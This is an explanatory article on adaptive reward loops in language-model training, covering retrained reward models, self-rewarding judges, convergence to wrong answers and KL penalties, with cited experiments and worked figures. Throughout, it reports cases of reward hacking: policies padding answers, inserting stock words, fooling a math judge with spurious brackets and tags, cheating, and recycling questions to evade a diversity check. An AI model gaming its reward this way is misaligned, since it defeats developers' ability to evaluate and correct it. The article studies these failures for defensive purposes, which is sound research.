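# Anchoring adaptive reward loops to human labels, reference policies and audits

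## How a reward that is retrained alongside a model can drift

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics or programming, the score can come from checking the final result or running tests. Summaries and advice can't be checked this way, so developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer and use its predictions as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

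Researchers call the model in training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. Either a reward model or a judge evaluates the policy's answers. Developers fit a reward model to comparisons between answers so that it gives each answer a score. A judge is a language model that scores or compares answers on request, and it may be the policy itself. Either way, the score is a substitute for the true reward, which is how good an answer is by the standard people intend. People usually can't observe the true reward directly.

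In an adaptive reward loop, developers train a policy on a reward signal while updating that signal using the policy's own output. The policy and the reward can come to fit each other closely and stop changing even when the reward favors something other than what people want. An anchor is any part of the loop that developers add to tie it to human intent and that the loop itself does not determine.

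### One round of the loop

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a simple version of the loop. It starts with a policy that developers have fine-tuned on example answers. For each prompt, the policy writes two answers and a labeller marks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to the marked pairs, train the policy to score well on it, and repeat the process with pairs from the new policy. Labels on answers from the current policy are called on-policy labels.

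Wolf and colleagues replaced the human labellers a product would use with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, far larger than the reward models they were training (70 million and 160 million). They ran four rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Such a stand-in is called a gold reward. It is not the true reward, but an experimenter can consult it at any time to check whether a policy that scores higher on the learned reward is also improving by the standard that produced the labels.

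Fitting the reward model takes a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about which answer the labeller will choose. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the labeller picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the total loss small. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the comparisons fix only the differences between scores. The comparisons also don't directly fix the score of an answer unlike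 any in the data, which the model still scores by extrapolation.

When the developers then train the policy, they normally subtract a charge for moving away from a reference policy, which is a fixed or occasionally updated model, often the one that training started from. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each possible answer, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Then average these logarithms, weighting each by the policy's own probability for that answer:

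KL(policy, reference) = Σ policy(y) × ln(policy(y) / reference(y)).

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference gives each a probability of 50%, and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or 0.37 nats. The divergence is much larger when the policy often gives an answer that the reference almost never gives. If the reference put 99.9% on one answer and 0.1% on the other, a policy that split evenly between them would be 2.8 nats away. A coefficient, β, converts nats into units of reward. The penalty for moving from 50/50 to 90/10 is 0.037 at β = 0.1, but only 0.000037 at the 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used.

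In each new round, developers also choose how much to keep from earlier rounds. They can fit the reward model to only the latest comparisons, to all the comparisons so far, or to a sample from every round. They can use the newest reward model or average it with earlier ones, and they can keep training the latest policy or restart from the original one.

### Why developers retrain the reward

Training a policy changes its answers, which is enough to make a reward model less accurate. The reward model was trained on comparisons of the old policy's answers, so as the policy changes, the reward model has to score kinds of answers that were not in its training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces the problem to high scores, which stop matching human preferences because developers fitted the reward model to an early model's answers, and those were mostly poor. Training moves the policy toward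 good answers, but the reward model's training data contains few of them.

Suppose that the early answers are at most 200 words long and that people tend to prefer the longer of two. A reward model could learn "longer is better" and predict those comparisons well. A policy trained on this reward model would then be rewarded for writing 800 words, though the data contains no answers that long to show whether people like them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, calls the difference between true reward and learned reward the proxy gap. It describes strong optimisation as pushing the policy into regions where the reward model had little data and the gap is wide. Overoptimisation means continuing to train after increases in learned reward stop bringing increases in true reward.

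The apparent remedy for an out-of-date reward model is to collect comparisons on what the policy writes now and fit the model again. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a model that grades written critiques. Because the critiques change during training, the procedure updates the grader in every iteration on samples with human labels before using it to score the rest.

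This kind of updating is now ordinary practice. Wang and colleagues describe alignment work as a cycle in which developers retrain reward models, revise the written principles that guide them and strengthen judges, then optimise the policy again. The evaluator and the policy each adjust to the other, which they call evaluator-policy co-adaptation. The methods they list range from repeated rounds of preference training to systems in which one model both writes and judges the answers. In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern well beyond chatbots, in robot control and in coding agents whose unit tests change along with the code.

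Laboratories' technical reports are better evidence than surveys of methods for what goes into released models, and several describe training loops in which human input is small or shrinking. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gave up separate reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The policy itself does the grading, and reinforcement learning improves its writing and its judging together, with only a minimal set of human annotations. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2, ranks its own answers to open-ended prompts against rubrics. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) says its developers keep updating this internal critic on the model's current answers to prompts where a program can verify the result. The method assumes that judgment improved on checkable tasks carries over to creative writing.

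Human labelling shrank over the course of a single project in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the researchers trained a verifier on the scores. The verifier then rewarded a proof-writing model, whose new proofs were harder to assess and became training data for the next verifier. In the last two iterations, an automatic procedure that pooled many verdicts from the models replaced human annotation entirely. Checks found that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but proofs are a favourable case because experts can largely agree on whether a step holds.

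Some designs keep part of the reward system fixed. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training a model that writes the grading rubrics. Each is updated for a set number of steps while the other is held fixed, and the judge that applies the rubrics never changes.

### What retraining adds

A fixed reward model can be badly wrong, but its errors don't change. When the reward model is retrained alongside the policy, its training data depends on the policy. Labellers compare answers the policy currently gives, so an answer it has stopped giving drops out of the new comparisons, and a mistaken low score for that answer may never be corrected. If the policy is also the judge, it also affects the labels.

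Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyze what such feedback can do over many rounds in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They study Identity Preference Optimization, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and has an exact solution. In each round, the new policy's odds between two answers equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(s × d), where d is the difference between the answers' average win rates against the sampled answers and s sets how strongly training pursues wins.

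Suppose there are two possible answers, a long one and a short one, and labellers pick the long one 60% of the time, so d is 0.1. If s is 10 and the reference starts at 50/50, one round multiplies the odds of the long answer by e, about 2.7, and the policy gives it 73% of the time. If the reference stays fixed, a second round gives 73% again. But developers often replace the reference with the latest policy, and then each round multiplies the odds by e again. The policy gives the long answer 88% of the time after two rounds, 95% after three and over 99% after five, even though labellers still pick it only 60% of the time, whether from a real preference or a habit of skimming.

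In this two-answer case, the moving reference causes all of the amplification, because the choice of which answers to sample cancels out. With more answers, sampling matters too. Chen and colleagues prove that, for certain orderly patterns of preference, drawing more comparisons from the answers already in favour widens the gaps between them in the trained policy. They also prove that some settings of the loop never converge. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, heavy updates on the policy's own samples can keep the policy oscillating.

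Their model assumes that the underlying preferences stay fixed. When the evaluator changes too, there is less to stop it and the policy from drifting together. Wang and colleagues warn that a loop without outside grounding can collapse into shortcuts shared by the policy and the evaluator.

### Where a loop can come to rest

A fixed point of an adaptive reward loop is a pair of policy and reward signal that another round leaves unchanged. Similar fixed points have been studied for predictions that alter what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a model performatively stable if it is optimal on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The paper distinguishes this from a performative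 optimum, which is the model with the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own use would produce.

The two differ in a simplified version of their coin example. A model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the forecast influences the coin, whose actual chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ. When θ is zero, the coin comes up heads 70% of the time, so retraining moves the forecast to 70%. That raises the coin's chance of heads to 74%, the next forecast to 74%, and the coin's chance to 74.8%. The process settles at the performatively stable point, where both are 75%. Yet a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188). This forecast is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the overshoot adds.

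Someone who wanted a fair coin would be unhappy with both results. A performative optimum is best only by the loss in use, which here is squared error. Training in an adaptive reward loop similarly optimises a learned score, which may differ from the true reward. In *Performative Prediction*, a later survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) liken a stable point to an echo chamber because the data that reach the model give no reason to change it, even though a better model may exist.

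The first of three separate questions is whether the loop converges. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining converges under certain conditions and can fail to converge when any of them is missing. With the cyclic preferences described above, a loop may cycle indefinitely.

A reward that is retrained alongside a model may not always converge to the same place. An old argument about election forecasts, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell, shows why. If we plot the outcome against the published forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1, a continuous curve must meet the diagonal at least once, and the forecast at that point comes true. But the curve may cross the diagonal three times, giving three self-fulfilling forecasts. Similarly, a reward loop with several fixed points can end in different places depending on its first policy or its first batch of labels.

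A loop could reach the same policy from every start, and that policy could still be bad and not what people want. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving system whose judge was sensitive to keywords, so the optimiser raised the score by imitating the wording instead of being precise. When the developers tuned a judge on ten cases, it came to fit those ten rather than human judgment in general. The paper concludes that an optimiser converges to the boundary its grader draws between good and bad, which matches the boundary of the task only as far as the grader is accurate.

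The four anchors act on different parts of the loop. New human comparisons act on the labels, because in every round people judge which of the current policy's answers is better. A fixed set of human labels acts on the training data. Developers include the same human-marked examples each time they refit the reward model, and disagreeing with them raises the reward model's loss. The KL penalty acts on the policy, penalizing its distance from the reference policy however high the learned reward climbs. Audits act on the schedule, since people check a sample of answers or scores at set intervals, and a bad result may lead to relabelling and retraining. Developers can combine these anchors. The loop that Wolf and colleagues ran had both a KL penalty and new comparisons in every round, but the comparisons came from the gold reward instead of people.

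## The case for letting the loop steady itself without human labels

Three of the four anchors need people, who are slow and expensive. A loop that changes its policy every round needs new human comparisons every round, and Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider this too labour-intensive to scale in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that the limits of human evaluators may cap the performance of models meant to surpass them.

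Freezing the reward model saves labour but limits how much the policy can improve. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a fixed judge can push a policy only towards preferences the judge already has. Once the judge can no longer tell the policy's answers apart, its scores no longer help the policy improve. Researchers who take this view want the judge to improve alongside the policy, with no new human labels. They expect each to improve the other, and Fu and colleagues offer a proof that such a loop settles.

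### From self-rewarding models to co-trained judges

The idea took its present form in 2024, when Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models. A model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them itself. Training makes the model favour its highest-scored answer over its lowest-scored one, and the new model repeats the procedure. Training can stall when the model's judging doesn't keep up with its writing. To address this, Wu and colleagues introduced meta-rewarding the same year, in which the model also judges its own judgments and trains on the results.

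Shi and colleagues ran meta-rewarding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a GPT-4 baseline. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 34.2% in the first round but only to 37.5% by the third. The model also needed judging examples written by GPT-4o before it began.

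Mutual-Taught uses a separate reward model. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and training moves the policy towards the higher-ranked ones. Then the old and new policies both answer another set of prompts. The method assumes that the new policy's answer is the better one in each pair and refits the reward model to those comparisons, mixed with some of the reward model's earlier rankings.

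After two policy updates, with one reward update between them, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 reached 54.1%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical queries, it rose from 20.6% to 38.4%. Three policy updates with the original reward model kept frozen reached only 47.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 34.7% on Arena-Hard, so retraining the reward model helped. The reward model's average score also rose slightly, from 84.7 to 87.0, on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

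The weak point is the assumption that newer answers are better. Suppose the first reward model scores long answers too highly and the policy learns to pad. The newer answers are then padded, and the comparisons train the next reward model to favour padding even more. Mutual-Taught discards a pair if the current reward model strongly prefers the older answer, but that model scores padded answers highly, so these pairs pass the filter. Shi and colleagues warn of over-optimisation if the rounds continue without limit.

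J-Zero goes further towards solving this problem, because its judge never labels its own training data. A challenger model writes tasks, a solver answers them and the judge scores the answers. A higher score raises the solver's reward and lowers the challenger's. To train the judge, J-Zero has the challenger answer its own tasks too, and treats the solver's answers as better because only the solver has been trained to answer. It also has the solver answer a task in pieces, which the challenger combines into a full answer, and treats that as better than the solver's single attempt at the whole task.

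With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score on benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following rose from 44.9 to 54.4, and the average on open-ended chat and writing rose from 9.6 to 20.8. Scores kept rising through all ten rounds. When Chu and colleagues froze the judge, scores kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, ending at 52.7 and 16.4. This is the best evidence that an adaptive judge can keep a loop improving for longer than a frozen one.

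Chu and colleagues also had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, check the labels. It preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 87.9% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. The assembled answers won only 21.1% of their comparisons in the first round and didn't win more than half until the fourth, though they later won 70% to 80%. So for the first three rounds, Claude disagreed with most of the labels that favored assembled answers, and the judge had to rely on the solver–challenger pairs for sound training data.

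The "zero" in J-Zero refers to data added during the loop. Human judgment enters before the first round, because the judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an off-the-shelf reward model whose developers curated preference data with a mixture of human and AI work. Chu and colleagues also stop a run when its scores on benchmarks from outside the loop begin to drop.

### What Fu and colleagues prove

Benchmark gains don't explain why a loop like this should settle. Fu and colleagues study a simplified version in which the model's confidence in an answer is the reward. If p_t(y) is the probability that the policy in round t gives answer y to a prompt, the reward is

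r_t(y) = ln p_t(y).

In each round, the model answers n prompts twice. The difference between the two answers' log-probabilities serves as their difference in reward, and the next model trains on these differences with a KL penalty for diverging from the current model. The reference policy therefore changes every round, and the loop uses no outside feedback.

The analysis tracks a quantity called the policy condition number. For each prompt, take the model's most likely answer, y*_t, and divide 1 by its probability. The average over prompts is

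κ_t = average of 1 / p_t(y*_t).

The condition number is 1 for a model that is certain of every answer and nearly 1,000 for one that spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 answers. Long answers make the number very large. If every word-piece in a 100-piece answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003 and contributes about 38,000 to the average.

The first theorem says that one round may not be enough. Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the new model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one half. Above one half, a decoder that always picks the likeliest next word-piece is sure to find the favourite, and below it the decoder can miss. For some hard problems, whatever the training method, the share of failures is at least of the order of

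√(κ_0 × ln|Π| / n),

where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. If the starting model is so unsure that κ_0 × ln|Π| is about as large as n, a single round fails on a substantial share of prompts.

More rounds help because the condition number contracts. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Fu and colleagues show that

κ_T ≤ U + q^T × (κ_0 − U), with q ≈ 1 / (1 + √(nc)).

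Here U is the level at which the condition number settles, and c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round. With 10,000 samples and c = 0.25, q is about 1/51, so each round removes about 98% of the remaining gap. The main theorem turns this into a limit on the share of prompts for which the model, after T rounds, still gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less. That share is at most of the order of

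1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

The second term in the brackets represents the starting model's influence, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The remaining error is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of samples halves it.

These results assume that the lowest confidence c and the margin γ both stay above zero, where γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite answer and the runner-up on any prompt in any round. They also assume that the set of available models contains the exact solution to the training problem, and that the KL penalty is weak, with β no larger than about 1/√n. The proofs cover finite sets of models and a simple linear family, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that extending them to full language models is still an open problem.

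The theorem gives weak support to the claim that iteration overcomes a poor start. By definition, c is a minimum that includes the starting model, so κ_0 can't be larger than 1/c. The term that fades is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and going from one round to infinitely many can at best halve the guaranteed error. A very unsure starting model also makes c small, which makes the lasting term large. The loop may still do much better than the theorem guarantees.

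### How the loop becomes sure of a wrong answer

A larger difficulty is that the theorem's "optimal" answer, y*_t, is whichever answer the model assigns the highest probability. Correctness is not part of the reward, the condition number or the error rate.

A model might give the wrong answer to a two-answer question a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.4. Its condition number is 1/0.6, or 1.67, and its margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so neither confidence nor margin is a problem. The exact solution to one round of training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where the reward r is the logarithm of that probability, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises the odds between the two answers to the power 1 + 1/β.

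With β = 1, each round squares the odds in favour of the wrong answer, which start at 1.5 to 1. The model gives the wrong answer 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two, 96% after three and 99.8% after four. Meanwhile its condition number falls from 1.67 to almost 1, which is success by the theorem's measure. The weak penalties that the theorem requires speed up the shift to the wrong answer. With β = 0.1, the model gives it 98.9% of the time after a single round.

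Raising odds to a power above 1 never changes which answer is ahead, so each round makes the model more certain of the answer it favoured at the start, at least under exact updates. Fu and colleagues do say that the early rounds align the model with itself and don't fit an outside preference. They also describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but in this example it amplifies one almost to certainty. If the right answer had started at 0.6, the same updates would have improved the model.

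Much the same happens when the reward comes from a vote. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) study models that answer a question many times and earn a reward for agreeing with the majority. They prove that the policy converges on the initial majority answer if that answer stays in the majority from round to round. In the two-answer example with β = 1, full updates would raise the probability of the wrong answer from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%.

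They trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and at first voting worked as well as training on the correct answers. Later the model's answers agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence, only three switched between right and wrong. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, a 2026 analysis of several label-free rewards, also ties success to the base model's initial abilities.

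Small training sets were safer, and He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong still improved scores on other mathematics tests. They suggest that training on so few problems barely changes the policy as a whole, so the model can assign more probability to wrong answers on those 32 problems and also to right answers elsewhere.

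Defenders of self-rewarding can reasonably reply to the two-answer example that real systems ask the model for a verdict, and a model may recognise a mistake that it often makes. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. They rewarded the model according to its own verdicts, which became less accurate around step 200 as training pushed the policy towards exploiting them. The accuracy then recovered, and the true score rose throughout. Self-judgment is most promising on tasks like this, where checking is much easier than answering. It is less clear how a model would check advice or a short story.

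### What happens without outside labels

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to judge from its own rewards. The method trains one model both to answer and to evaluate, using a mix of three kinds of data. For reasoning problems, a program checks the answer. For open-ended instructions, the model scores its own answers. For preference data, in which people or other models have already ranked the answers, the model earns a reward for reproducing the ranking.

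With the full mixture, the method scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2, against 42.2 for training against a separate reward model. The model also became a good judge, scoring 85.2 on RewardBench when trained on preference and reasoning data, against 83.6 for the separate reward model. Without the preference data, but still with reasoning problems that had checked answers, it scored 62.4, only about five points above the untrained base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that, at least from a base model, purely self-generated rewards can't bootstrap a reliable evaluator. Since some of the rankings came from AI, the experiment shows that the loop needs outside preferences, but not that they must come from humans.

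Other loops improve at first and then decline. R-Zero, a 2025 system that builds its own curriculum, rewards a challenger for questions on which the solver's answers split about evenly, and trains the solver on its own majority answers. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tracked it for five rounds with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then dropped to 42.9 by the fifth. The 8-billion-parameter version fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1. Chu and colleagues, using a somewhat different set of tests, found that R-Zero peaked after two rounds.

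Li and colleagues trace the decline to repetition. R-Zero penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch, but it compares only their wording and keeps no record of earlier rounds. The challenger could therefore recycle old questions in new words. The penalty fell during training, as though the questions were becoming more varied, while the share that GPT-4o recognised as repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

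R-Diverse, a successor to R-Zero, stores earlier questions and compares the methods needed to solve them. It kept improving through the fifth round and reached 52.6, so self-training doesn't have to break down after three rounds. (Another successor, R-Few, adds a small set of human examples.) But researchers, not the loop, found the fault in R-Zero after benchmarks with known answers had shown that something was wrong, and a loop that trains on advice or fiction has no such answers to check against.

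### Can a language model spot the exploits?

A language model might do some of the work of finding exploits during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large model reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores. It looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to reward and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every answer against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty leaves the list when the policy stops triggering it.

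The researchers tried this on clinical counselling and creative writing, training a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps. Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the answers got worse. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, the policy without penalties peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in training. With Dynalize, it peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84. On a creative writing benchmark, the late average was 60.8 with penalties and 56.0 without.

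GLM 5.2, the model that wrote the penalties, also graded the main MindEval results, which could have biased them. But the advantage held when another model, Kimi-K3, graded the results, with late averages of 4.05 and 3.59. Overoptimisation seems to have slowed considerably, though MindEval scores still fell slightly from their peak.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model. They made about 15,000 comparisons in which an answer free of the discovered habits beat one that showed them, added these to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. This is evidence that one round of corrections won't permanently fix a reward model, and a reason to watch for exploits throughout training.

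Dynalize still relies on human judgments of quality. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model was also trained on human choices. The penalties only subtract from those models' scores. The large model can describe a habit only after it has appeared in several answers, so the penalties also come late. If both the large model and the reward model rate a habit as good writing, it won't be penalized.

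## The case for penalising distance from a reference policy

A KL penalty can restrain a bad habit even when every model in the loop treats it as good writing. It lowers the reward for any move away from the reference policy, so nobody has to notice or describe the habit, and it needs no new labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, gives the usual rationale that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on, which are also of reasonable quality.

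If the reference policy stays fixed in an adaptive loop, the penalty also limits how far the best policy can move under any reward within a given range, including rewards nobody foresaw.

### The best policy under the penalty

For each prompt, developers want the policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence:

Σ policy(y) × r(y) − β × Σ policy(y) × ln(policy(y) / reference(y)).

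The solution comes from reweighting the reference by the exponential of the reward. Call the result the tilted policy:

tilted(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z = Σ reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β × ln(tilted(y) / reference(y)) + β × ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the reference cancels and leaves

β × ln Z − β × KL(policy, tilted).

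Only the second term depends on the policy. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the tilted one. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the best policy gives the higher-reward answer 88% of the time, or at odds of e² to 1.

Now suppose that every reward lies between −R and R. The factor exp(r/β) is then at most exp(R/β). Z is an average of such factors, so it is at least exp(−R/β). Dividing one by the other gives

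policy(y) / reference(y) ≤ exp(2R/β).

With R = 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is exp(4), or about 55. If the reference gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts, the best policy gives it at most 55 times in a million. The same limit applies to any group of answers taken together, such as all answers that recommend a dangerous dose.

The derivation uses only the reward's range. The limit therefore holds even if developers retrain the reward model every round on bad labels and it starts to reward padding, as long as its scores stay in range, the reference stays fixed and each round reaches its optimum. Under the same conditions, any fixed point of the loop must also lie within the limit. None of the other anchors has a limit this simple.

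The limit weakens rapidly as β gets smaller. With scores between −1 and 1, the factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.2 and 485 million at β = 0.1. At β = 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used, it has more than 8,000 digits. Reward models also have no natural maximum score, so developers who want the limit have to clip the scores or squeeze them into a fixed range.

Training only approximates the optimum, because nobody can list every possible answer and reweight it. Developers can measure the divergence during training, but a small divergence guarantees less than a limit on how much likelier each answer can become. If no answer can become more than 55 times likelier, the divergence can't exceed 4 nats. But a policy 4 nats from the reference could give a one-in-a-million answer a third of the time, if it kept the relative odds of all the other answers the same.

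The limit is also based on a single answer with a single score. An agent that takes many steps can collect reward at each one. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example with two actions, which have rewards of 1 and 0 and which the reference chooses equally often. At β = 0.5, the best policy takes the rewarded action 88% of the time, or 1.76 times as often as the reference. A run of ten rewarded actions is then about 290 times as likely as under the reference, and a run of 20 is about 83,000 times as likely. The ratio grows without bound as runs get longer.

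### When the reference moves

If a loop replaces the reference with the latest policy after each round and the reward stays the same, the reweighting compounds. After k rounds the policy is proportional to

reference(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β).

A single run with the original reference and a penalty coefficient of β/k has this same optimum. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, the limit on the likelihood ratio grows from 55 after one round to about 3,000 after two and 485 million after five. The penalty still slows the policy's movement, but it no longer keeps the policy near a fixed reference.

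If developers retrain the reward between rounds, the exponent becomes the sum of all the rewards so far, divided by β. Old mistakes then stay in the policy. Suppose the reward model in round one wrongly scores a padded answer one point above a concise one, and later reward models correctly score them equally. At β = 0.5, round one multiplies the odds of the padded answer by 7.4. With a fixed reference, round two undoes this completely, because the best policy depends only on the latest reward. With a moving reference, the odds stay 7.4 times too high until some later reward model actually prefers the concise answer. (Restarting each round from the original supervised model, as some versions of repeated RLHF do, avoids the build-up.)

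So a moving reference seems to act like a fixed one with a weaker penalty, except that the effects of errors last a long time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equivalence for an unchanged reward, but reports experiments that don't fit it.

They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model for training and a larger gold reward model for checking. One run kept its reference fixed with β = 0.06. Another used β = 0.3 and reset the reference to the current policy every 200 steps. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar learned rewards, as the algebra predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the dataset's own summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without. Resets also helped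 a larger Pythia model and a smaller Qwen model, but made almost no difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.0% against 82.5%).

Ackermann and colleagues think the path that training takes explains this. Exploits of a reward model often sit on narrow peaks, where a slight change to an answer changes its score sharply. Training for a long time after each reset, past the point where the learned reward stops rising, seems to move the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model agrees better with the gold reward. When they kept the reference fixed and lowered β step by step to match the resets, the gold reward improved but stayed lower than with resets.

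These results mean the tilted policy is a poor guide to where real training stops, but they are weaker evidence that resets are safe. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets did slightly better than an ordinary penalty for the smallest of three models and worse for the other two (27.1% against 27.6%, and 49.2% against 52.8%). The reward model also stayed the same in every run, so the experiments didn't test the case where old mistakes build up.

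### What the penalty does for true reward

Limiting how far a policy moves from its reference is useful only if true reward is higher within the limit than beyond it. Most later work starts from the measurements by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for true reward and to label 100,000 comparisons. They fitted reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to these labels, then trained policies using the fitted models as the reward.

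The gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b are constants for a given reward model. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at exp(a/b). That is e times as far in d, so the whole gain is gone once the divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

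Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the learned reward at any given divergence but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, but because of it they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

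Later experiments have produced mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a policy trained on scores from a judge that did not reason before giving its verdicts. The researchers tried penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy exploited the training judge to a similar degree at every setting, as measured by a stronger judge.

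In other experiments, the penalty prevented a collapse. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a chatbot on a small reward model and checked it with a larger one. Without a penalty, the score from the larger model fell from 16.4 to 9.2. With the best KL coefficient, it rose to 16.8. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, with another small model as the judge. Without a penalty, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In this setting, models learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and made-up formatting tags. With a penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%.

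These successes are compatible with what Gao and colleagues saw. Training with the penalty gives better results than training for too long without it, though someone who could measure the gold reward might do as well by stopping early. Nobody can measure it in real training, so a penalty that developers set in advance has some value.

The penalty can also reduce accuracy when the reward is sound. When a program checked the mathematics answers, the penalty made little difference to the model with 1.5 billion parameters but cut the accuracy of a smaller one from 52.1% to 44.2%. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case where ordinary training was already making the model cheat less. A strong penalty pulled the model back to its original mixture of honest and cheating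 answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

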